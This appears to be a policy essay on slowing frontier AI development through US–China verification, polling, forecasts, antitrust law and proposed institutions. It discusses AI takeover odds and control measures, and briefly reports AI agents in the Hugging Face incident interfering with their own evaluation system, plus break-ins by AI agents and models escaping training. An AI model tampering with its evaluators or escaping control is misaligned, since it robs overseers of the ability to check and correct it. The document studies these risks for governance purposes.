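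Parts of the system exist, but nobody has built the whole thing, and Cankaya published the design as a working draft to attract criticism. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the firm is building a pilot of the re-running method on one rack of Nvidia servers. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test bed where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Memory wiping is further behind. In Amodo's first test, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

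Two other methods come from cryptography and chip design. With confidential computing, a chip certifies which software it is running. Some chips already do this, but a Chinese inspector would have to trust an American manufacturer's keys, and the method does not yet suit the largest models. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner proves mathematically that a declared model produced an answer, without revealing the model. Producing the proof has usually taken many orders of magnitude more computing than producing the answer, though researchers have narrowed the gap in the last two years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. This would require new chips, so it would not cover the millions already in use.

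| Method | What it can show | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and factory audits | Where chips went | In use for export controls | Smuggling |
| Satellites and electricity records | Where large sites are | In use | Small sites |
| Power sensors | How busy a site is | Early tests | The owner can disguise the work |
| Re-running recorded work | Whether the declared model was running | Prototypes, with a pilot under way | False alarms |
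| Memory wiping | That servers hold no hidden model | First test | Far too slow |
| Confidential computing | Which software is running | In use, but not for the largest models | Trust in the manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Which model produced an answer | Demonstrated | Very heavy computing |
| Licences built into chips | That only permitted chips work | Only designed | Needs new chips |
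| Inspectors and interviews | What researchers are doing | In use in other industries, and starting in AI | Exposes secrets |

### The cost and the wait

The AI Futures Project thinks the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion in total and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a centre like xAI's Colossus, which had about $7 billion of hardware in March 2025, that would be $7 million to $70 million. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Because these percentages are targets, they do not confirm the AI Futures Project's estimate.

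Slower training may cost more than the equipment. Re-running works best if a model gives exactly the same output every time, and the AI company Thinking Machines reports that the software for this makes its training about 5% slower. At Colossus, that would be like losing $350 million worth of chips. The total cost of checking would still be small compared with the revenue companies would give up by slowing AI development, so it is unlikely to prevent an agreement.

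Time is a more serious problem. *Introducing Plan A* says the technology needs one to two years, and the forum post on slowing training allows about a year for the stronger checks. Participants at the May workshop thought higher-assurance systems were becoming feasible, but many of the methods were not ready for use at scale. One to two years seems plausible for a first working system, but optimistic for one that a hostile intelligence service has tried hard to defeat. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures before any agreement exists.

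### Inspectors in the laboratory

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the two countries need not wait for any of this equipment. Each could send inspectors into the other's frontier companies with permission to read internal messages, code and experiment records, and to watch and question employees. The companies already keep most of these records, and many log their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could start by asking the purpose of the jobs that use the most compute. These inspections would come much closer than counting chips to what a slowdown of AI research would require, because inspectors could see whether AI systems are designing their own successors.

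Inspection would also show each country nearly everything the other's companies know. AI Frontiers replies that trade secrets already leak through spying, hacking and staff who change jobs. They do to some extent, but stealing a secret takes time and may fail, while an inspector would get it on the first day. The United States would also give away more than it received, since its companies are ahead. Coe and Vaynman found that arms agreements fail when inspection exposes too much, and inspecting whole companies would expose a great deal.

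Cankaya's sealed environment is meant to avoid this. Physical isolation might limit what a dishonest inspector could smuggle out to about 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, copying a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but copying a one-page description of a new training method would take less than half a minute. Models are therefore much easier to protect than ideas, which are what a follower would most want.

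Plan A removes the problem by having companies publish their research methods anyway. But a hidden project could read them too.

People can reveal things that records do not, such as a second team working elsewhere. The UN brief lists whistleblower protection as a method of verification. An American engineer who reported a secret project might lose a job and need a lawyer, while a Chinese engineer might be defying the government and could need a way to get a whole family out of the country. The AI Futures Project expects reliable lie detectors to help expose secret projects by 2040, but none exist yet.

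### A hidden project with 1% of the chips

Suppose the declared data centres hold the equivalent of 200 million H100s, as in the Plan A scenario for early 2029, and one government has hidden another 1%, or 2 million. The hidden compute would be about as much as China's entire AI compute at the end of 2025. The government wants to match a training run of 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, the size that Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* gives for the end of the decade if training compute quadruples every year.

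At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and 40% efficiency, the hidden chips perform a combined 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. They would need about 12 years to complete the run, which the declared chips, working together, could complete in about six weeks.

Better algorithms would shorten the 12 years. If the computing needed halves every year, the project finishes soonest by waiting three years, until the run needs an eighth as much, and then training for a year and a half. The table gives the shortest total time, including the wait, for different rates of progress.

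| Yearly fall in computing needed | With 1% hidden | With 0.1% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 119 years |
| One third | 6.3 years | 12 years |
| Half | 4.5 years | 7.8 years |
| Two thirds | 3.2 years | 5.3 years |

If algorithms don't improve, finding nine-tenths of the hidden chips means the rest take ten times as long to do the same work. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every year, finding those chips adds only 3.3 years. Careful chip counting would therefore become less and less useful under a treaty that controls chips but lets algorithms improve quickly.

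*Introducing Plan A* reports a longer estimate: a hidden project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade before it could give its owner a decisive advantage. That is a harder goal to reach, and Plan A also deliberately holds back better algorithms. The estimate is reasonable if that restraint works. The table similarly shows a wait of more than ten years for a project with 1% of the chips only if algorithms hardly improve.

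The example leaves out several things that would slow the project down. The project would need chips for experiments as well as for the final run, and some of its chips might wear out within about five years. It would also have to hide its electricity use and keep its staff quiet the whole time. But a government might not need to match the largest run to gain an advantage, particularly if it could steal a trained model and build on it.

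### What a chip count misses

Some useful research needs very little hardware. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a group of 16 H100s could stay outside monitoring. Such a group, running at 40% efficiency, would need about five years to reach the treaty's maximum of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so nobody could secretly train a large model on it. But it could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the most the treaty allows without approval, in 18 days. That is enough to test many ideas for better algorithms, and satellites would not detect it. The treaty bans this kind of research, but inspectors would have to enforce the ban mainly through interviews, records and informants.

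This matters more if a discovery made on a few chips can make a large difference. A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points out that sudden leaps in algorithms that work far below the frontier's scale have been rare. But that record comes from a time when people did the research, and an AI system that could test thousands of ideas might find what people missed. The forum post on slowing training says that "all bets are off" if an agreement begins while AI is already speeding up its own development, because AI might invent training methods that get around the checks. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that checks would fail altogether once university-grade hardware could train a dangerous model.

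Monitoring chips also doesn't fully reveal how people use a permitted model. A company allowed to run a model for customers might also use it to design the next one or to break into a rival's network. Cankaya considers using approved models for banned purposes the hardest violation to detect. The hardware and the model would both match what the company declared, so inspectors would have to examine the requests sent to the model, which may contain customers' private data or military plans.

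Every verification system also produces false alarms. If inspectors re-run five million jobs a day and a harmless fault spoils one in a million, they will find five apparent violations daily. A government that treats each as cheating will soon destroy the agreement, but ignoring them all gives the other side an excuse for real violations. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system first, learn its usual errors, and agree on steps for investigating a mismatch until they can tell whether a fault or cheating caused it.

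In some of the failures that the AI Futures Project imagines for Plan A, monitoring detects the problem but the people in charge do not act on it. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or leaders approve a risky model because they want the project to succeed.

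## Surveys and forecasts of political support

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, so a slower path might win political support in at least one of the two leading countries. The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each party.

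The AP-NORC interviews took place while OpenAI was pausing some of its training and two weeks after Amodei's first essay, but public concern was already about as high in February, before the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, while 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave a definite answer, yet the share who said "too fast" was hardly any higher. People who are unsure about AI apparently do not favour a slowdown when pressed to choose.

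The parties may be moving apart on AI. At the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. That gap was five points, compared with 22 in the AP-NORC poll. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would benefit, and some Republicans may have adopted his view over the summer. But the two polls used different samples and questions, so the change could be smaller than it looks. If the parties are moving apart, a slowdown could become a partisan issue, with one Congress passing a law and the next repealing it.

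### When slowing down has a price

Polls come closer to the real decision when they make people choose between tradeoffs, rather than only asking whether AI is moving too fast. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to take their time and build AI properly, even if breakthroughs came later. The other 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if they made mistakes.

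That question left out China, but including China made little difference in a Fox News poll of registered voters later that year. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about 80% preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, while 20% preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Caution was an easy choice because the question left out the possible downsides of a careful approach.

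Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters said they preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead. This is the best evidence here that voters would accept some loss of position. But "stricter rules" could mean a month of extra testing or a ten-year halt, and voters who accept the first might reject the second.

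Support for fast AI development rises when pollsters ask people to consider China taking the lead. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, 19% at first wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. That rose to 33% after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, though half of voters still preferred limits. In a real debate over a slowdown, opponents would repeat this argument for months and supporters would respond, so opinion could shift by much more or less than 14 points. Only 4% of Americans in the poll had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with rules. A president who signed a deal with China would therefore need inspections that convinced voters as well as the military.

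Pollsters can also make people more cautious. Before asking for people's views, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told them that some AI programs had violated regulations, given incorrect information or treated groups unfairly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asks whether government regulation of AI so far is too little, too much or about right. Its wording is more neutral, but respondents can answer "too little" without accepting any trade-off.

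None of these polls includes a question on whether the United States should slow down if China refuses to, or for how long. A useful question would specify the length of the delay and its consequence, such as a one-year delay that let Chinese companies catch up. CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, comes closest to showing a limit on what Americans want. It found that they want to slow AI development but not stop it, which favours pacing over the halt in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

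RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans also care strongly about keeping a competitive edge over China. Many think the United States has already lost it. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said they were equal and a third were not sure. On most tests, however, Chinese models are several months behind American ones.

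It is hard to predict how voters would respond if they learned that the US is ahead. They might agree to give up some of that lead for safety, or they might become more anxious to protect it. Believing that China is ahead does not seem to make people support racing. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead (43% to 30%), and they are also more likely to say that AI is developing too fast.

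### What people want to slow down

People who say AI is moving too fast may be worried about something other than frontier training. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks "running up and down I-35". A pause in training new frontier models would not keep those trucks off the road, because companies could keep deploying existing systems.

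Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March 2026 and found that 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses driven by AI, while 16% were not. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said this of competing with China.

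A government that slowed frontier AI development while companies replaced workers with existing models could therefore lose much of its support. Plan A includes a Citizen's Dividend partly for this reason. The more modest proposals, such as Amodei's three steps, mostly concern the safety of new models and would do little for Theusch.

### How much they care

Polls about AI seldom show how much people care about it compared with prices, health care or immigration. Another poll of about 1,000 registered voters, by Fox News, found that they considered AI regulation urgent. But people readily call things urgent when a pollster raises them, and Blue Rose Research found that voters did not see job losses from AI as an immediate threat. A better test would be whether voters would abandon a candidate they otherwise liked over AI, or accept higher taxes or slower growth to slow AI development.

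Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A candidate might see that 39% as votes to win, but party leaders might equally conclude that voters will not reward them for fighting some of the country's richest companies. Only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but many of the 67% who disapproved would probably vote against him anyway.

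Public support alone appears to have little effect on legislation. TIME reported in 2024 that a large majority of voters, including Republicans and Democrats, were sceptical of competing with China by racing to build more powerful AI without regulation. More than two years later, no American law limits how fast a company may develop frontier AI. California requires only disclosure, and the White House Accord that companies signed is voluntary.

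This has an ordinary political explanation. A speed limit would impose large, immediate costs on a few companies, which can hire lobbyists to oppose it, while its benefits would be spread across everyone and hard to see even if it worked. An accident could change that by making the danger visible. Meanwhile, a disclosure law is much easier to pass because it lets politicians respond to public concern without making the companies slow down.

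Public anger could also lead to policies quite different from a third path. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement expects politicians to compete to offer the simplest answer, and thinks the government might take over the AI companies. The reader notes that the United States once banned alcohol. A government that owned the frontier companies could order them to slow down, but it could also race harder, and it would gain the concentrated power that many supporters of a slowdown fear.

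### Consent outside the American public

Countries allied with the United States might have to enforce an agreement or host its data centres. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports on a global poll in which people in key allied countries increasingly saw China as the leader in AI. This finding doesn't show whether they want AI development to slow down, but governments whose voters think China leads may be less willing to accept standards written in Washington.

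China's consent to a deal depends mainly on the Communist Party's leaders, whose private views opinion polls cannot measure. In the *AI 2040* scenario, they accept a deal because they fear unemployment, unrest, rogue AI and what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. These motives are all plausible, but the scenario assumes that they outweigh the leaders' wish to catch up.

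Evidence about experts and officials is also weak. The employees who signed the July letter chose to do so, and nobody counted the colleagues who disagreed. The officials and experts in RAND's Two Moonshots game were divided.

### The odds of an agreement

The people who wrote Plan A do not expect it to happen. They compared it with several other courses the United States might take, and five of them estimated how likely each one was. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects their figures. The last column of the table is Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if the government or companies tried each plan from early 2029.

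| Plan | What it involves | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verified international slowdown, with published research | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | Sabotaging China's AI projects and using the larger lead for safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | A slowdown of at least two months through US regulation, without sabotage | 8–25% | 45% |
| C | A slowdown of at least a month by the leading company, without regulation | 10–20% | 40% |
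| D | Racing at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

All five considered Plan D the most likely. A binding domestic limit, Plan C+, has better odds than a deal with China, as one would expect when only one government has to agree. But a two-month slowdown is a low threshold, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, soon became more hopeful. When Lawfare interviewed him in August, the host noted that he had raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face breach and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo also found the employees' letter very encouraging. The three-point increase is small given that the breach was then the most alarming AI incident on record, which suggests that he does not expect one accident to bring about a treaty.

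A deal would also have to last, and Lifland puts the chance that an international slowdown would collapse or become badly impaired within five years at about 35–40%. Combined with the group's 3–15% estimate for a deal forming, that gives roughly a 2–9% chance of a deal that forms and still works five years later. Both estimates are guesses, but they show why the group wants an agreement to achieve something useful early.

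Ryan Greenblatt, another of the plan's creators, says that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but is worth pushing for. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reports that Greenblatt had the second most accurate AI forecasts out of 413 entries in 2025. His record is a good reason to take his judgement seriously, though forecasting AI progress a year ahead differs from forecasting a treaty with no close precedent. The highest of the five estimates for Plan A is five times the lowest, so even people who share most of their assumptions have little idea how governments will behave.

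Critics of Plan A predict more bluntly that America would never agree, or that China never would. One critic, Kyle Corbitt, cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if Canada is chosen because the United States could easily seize the sites. This is a serious difficulty for a plan that relies on third countries, and good economic terms might not overcome it. Plan A could also work without third countries by using remote switches to destroy the chips, but the two governments would then have to trust the switches.

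Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario should have put serious domestic regulation before the deal with China. He argues that Americans already want regulation whatever China does, and that China would be more likely to join a system the US had already imposed on its own companies. The polls support his claim about Americans, but his claim about China is a guess about its leaders. The US government could test that guess without giving up much by adopting a modest limit and inviting China to match it.

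## The institutions a third path would need

For a slowdown to work, somebody has to judge when AI is becoming too dangerous, order a delay, check that companies and countries obey, punish those that cheat, reward those that keep participating, and decide when to speed up again. AI companies now do most of this for themselves, and hardly anyone does it between the United States and China.

| Job | What exists | What is missing | Who could supply it |
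|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Each company's own policy | One threshold for everyone | CAISI at home; the US–China dialogue abroad |
| Authority to delay | Executive orders on who may use a model | A standing power over training and release | Congress |
| Inspection | Outside evaluators, by invitation | A legal right of entry, and any inspection between states | Congress; a US–China agreement |
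| Response to violations | Penalties for failing to disclose | Penalties for going too fast | Regulators and courts; governments that control chip supplies |
| Rewards for staying in | Chips and models that the US can offer or withhold | An offer tied to restraint | The US and its chipmaking allies |
| Speeding up or leaving | Companies' own judgement | Agreed tests and notice periods | The law or treaty that sets the limits |

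### Amodei's five principles

Congress could fill most of the domestic gaps with one law. In November Amodei proposed five elements for it, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
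2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test every frontier model for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people.
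5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The first three would require every company to do what a few already do voluntarily. The fourth is a newer idea. Amodei suggests a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period substantially.

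Lifland estimates that a wait of this length, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He assumes the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. If the wait applied only to "significantly" better models, a company could make a string of small improvements and use each one immediately. The agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its wait.

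The AI Futures Project suggested that developers wait perhaps nine months before using a new model for AI research. The public would probably be using the model by then, so outsiders would have time to find its faults before it worked on its successors. The rule should also appeal to people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development, because if they are right, it will hardly slow anything. Auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do. The group would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

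The power most open to abuse is the power to block a model, which the government used on Anthropic's best models in June. Amodei wants such decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. But a process can at least require officials to give reasons and allow companies to appeal.

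Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas. Companies would stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had obeyed the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but adds that liability alone would not give companies enough reason to be safe, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that destroys it along with everyone else.

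The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate, because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

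### Choosing a threshold

The industry has not settled what a speed limit on AI development should measure. Anton Leicht asks whether it should be what models can do, how much compute companies use, or how companies divide their resources between current models and new ones (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

Amodei is interested in blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland's group would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. An auditor can count compute, but whether safety has improved enough is a judgment the company will dispute. But a compute cap slows safe and dangerous work alike. Most of the delay also comes early, when models are weaker, although the group thinks extra time is more useful later.

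The group's proposed cap on risk would use the average of several outside assessors' estimates. As an illustration, the group suggests limiting each of three companies to about a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If all three ran at that limit, the combined chance of a takeover would reach 40% in 17 months. American regulators limit the chance of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft to one in a billion per hour of flight. One per cent a month is about 14,000 times that rate, and an AI takeover would be a much worse disaster. The group acknowledges that the limit is enormously high and that companies might still find it extremely hard to meet.

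The law must also specify when the slowdown begins. The group is confident that strict limits make sense once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would help today, but all of them want the government to try out moderate ones now.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on which work slows or stops when they appear, instead of negotiating a speed. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, cleverer attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in chip use. Wagman thinks such a deal is possible without trust or shared values, because neither government gains if it loses control of its AI.

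This is a better starting point than a permanent speed limit, which would require the two governments to agree now on how dangerous AI will be in ten years. But some of the signs may already have appeared. AI's share of AI research rose sharply in the summer of 2026, and Wagman herself notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them. A government that wanted to keep going would press for signs that had not appeared yet, and the two governments could end up negotiating over speed again.

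### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Companies could act sooner than Congress by agreeing among themselves, but that might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way, since the companies would be promising not to develop or sell products.

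Safety may not be a defence under the Sherman Act. An engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the act's basic policy. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers.

The legal risk also depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a company stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and notifies its rivals, which then stop work on similar models. They all resume once they meet agreed safety standards. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, moderate if the companies sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, and high if they sign a contract with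 one another. The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause reliable are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued six days later. The subscribers claim that this was an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They may struggle to prove that an agreement existed, since the companies have slowed down at different times and by different amounts. But companies that lose antitrust cases pay triple damages, so their lawyers may advise against even lawful cooperation.

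#### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have sought a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

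Critics object that companies would use safety as an excuse to limit competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said, giving a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The European Union's antitrust chief argues that competition itself reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In most models of AI races, however, competition increases safety risks, though it may reduce other risks, such as high prices or poor service.

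The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a politically mixed group of antitrust experts about a special exemption from Congress, and nearly all of them also opposed it. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that reduce competition. Many did want government guidance. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

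The Justice Department and the FTC have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and in February 2026 asked for comments on new ones, according to the Mercatus Center. If new guidance proved too weak, Congress could copy the antitrust exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks, as a Lawfare article proposes.

Antitrust guidance is probably enough for sharing test results and incident reports. A promise to hold back products is much riskier, and a letter from the Justice Department would not stop customers or state governments from suing. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that orders companies to stop at defined thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would also let legislators, rather than the companies that profit from speed, decide how fast AI development goes.

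### Inspectors and penalties

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR, which has no such power, got OpenAI to monitor more of its training, but that fix did not slow OpenAI down.

The AI Futures Project suggests that the government certify private auditors, much as it relies on private bodies to certify ships. It thinks protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough to check how a company uses its compute if penalties were sufficiently harsh, though it would still prefer auditors inside the company. Creating a government agency that could compel audits might take an act of Congress.

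A fine may not deter a company that expects to win a huge market by being first. Since such a company cheats to gain time, the regulator could penalize it with delays instead. If using a model one day early added ten days to the company's next waiting period, cheating would lose the company time on average as long as auditors caught more than one violation in ten.

No court can impose such a penalty on China or the United States. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the rational choice. She once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere more cautious about dealing with those countries. A similar list for AI could make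 chip suppliers and cloud companies more cautious about countries that refuse inspection.

Such a list would work much better against a small country than against a great power. In 2023 the task force suspended Russia's membership but did not blacklist it. For Washington and Beijing, the main penalty would have to come from the other side, which could stop holding back on AI or stop supplying something valuable.

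### What China would get for slowing down

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposals as "fearmongering". Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, attributes this partly to China's opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy. He thinks the position could change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Salib and co-author Simon Goldstein expect China to refuse permanent second place, and they propose an exchange they call "trade throttling for pacing". The threat of throttling is meant to work because China would give up little by slowing down if Washington would otherwise slow it down anyway.

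The United States has the means to carry out such a threat, because the chips, the machines that make them and the best models to copy all come from America or its allies. But it has already carried out much of the threat by restricting China's access to chips since 2022 and closing a major loophole in November 2026. China will make concessions to get these limits lifted only if it believes Washington would lift them.

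Amodei would not lift the chip controls. He thinks the United States can have both safety and a lead if it combines domestic regulation with tighter controls on chips, a block on China's use of data centres abroad, and better protection against theft and distillation. He supports three bills that would help do this. The lead also gives the United States time to slow down at home. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That is longer than the measured gap of 4 to 8 months because China would have less to copy. Lifting the controls would also be hard to undo, since chips already in China could not be taken back.

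The case for trading the controls away is that China probably wants them removed more than anything else, and that they will be worth less in a few years if Chinese companies learn to make comparable chips. China will also see any agreement that leaves them in place as keeping it permanently in second place, which it refuses to accept.

Selling the chips in instalments would be a compromise. Suppose the United States promised 800,000 chips over two years, in eight equal shipments to monitored data centres, each after a clean inspection. If China cheated after the second shipment, it would keep 200,000 chips and lose the other 600,000. Stafford and Trager find a similar risk, that a follower may take a single large payment and go on racing. The temptation to cheat would grow as the last shipment approached, so the deal would have to keep offering newer chips. The United States would also have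 to accept a narrower lead to get China to slow down at all. Until inspection works, Washington has good reason to keep the controls, but it could state now the conditions for lifting them.

### Sharing the benefits with everyone else

Other countries could undermine a deal by hosting secret data centres or selling chips to a government that is cheating. They could also reasonably ask why they should wait longer for medical advances because two governments are afraid of each other. A deal would therefore have to offer them something in return for reporting their large data centres and admitting inspectors.

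The use of existing models is the easiest to share. A company could run its model in a member country's data centre under a long contract, so that patient records stay in the country and nobody can suddenly cut off access. Members could get each new model once companies had used it to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Sharing the trained model itself would be riskier, because anyone who copied it could remove its safeguards.

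Many countries lack the data centres to run a good model. If the two leading powers trained less, they would have spare compute and could set some aside for them. One per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 equalled about 220,000 H100 chips, roughly twice the number planned for one of the EU's gigafactories. A fund like the ozone treaty's could pay for electricity, local staff and work on neglected languages.

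Other countries would also want a vote on the thresholds, since the danger affects everyone. A large council would be slow in an emergency. One solution is to let the United States and China order a temporary stop immediately, but require the wider membership's approval to extend it.

### Speeding up again and leaving

An Anthropic Institute essay quoted by Felstead argues that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". What lifts the pause is the hardest to specify, because nobody has a test that would show superintelligence to be safe. A law could instead allow progress in steps. If outsiders tested a model for six months and found no serious problem that the company had failed to predict, the company could train a somewhat larger one.

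A country that slows down alone also needs a rule for speeding up if it is about to lose the race. The AI Futures Project would relax its limit on risk if China accelerated and tighten it if China adopted similar rules. This is sensible, but companies and defence officials would have a motive to exaggerate the threat, as happened with the missile gap in 1960. Congress could have CAISI use private tests to measure the gap between American and Chinese models every few months, and allow the limit to be relaxed only if the gap fell below a figure fixed in advance. CAISI could still overestimate the gap if China kept some models secret.

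Treaties usually let members leave after giving notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. In the example of a hidden project, the declared data centres of 2029 could complete the largest training run of the decade in about six weeks. A country that gave three months' notice and immediately began to race could complete two such runs before it formally left. Inspectors would therefore have to stay, and the limits would have to remain in force, until the notice period ended. A country determined to race could expel the inspectors, but the others would then know at once that they had to respond.

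### A minimal package and a maximal one

Governments could begin with much less than this. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two countries find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. A minimal package might add incident reports, shared tests for dangerous abilities, and bans on a few uses, such as AI attacks on power grids. A maximal package would also limit compute and research in both countries and include inspections.

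| Danger | Minimal package | Maximal package |
|---|---|---|
| A government mistakes a runaway AI agent for an attack | A quick report could prevent a clash | The same |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Shared tests could catch it before release | Also slows the arrival of more capable models |
| A model escapes during training | Others learn from the report | Fewer and better-watched training runs make it less likely |
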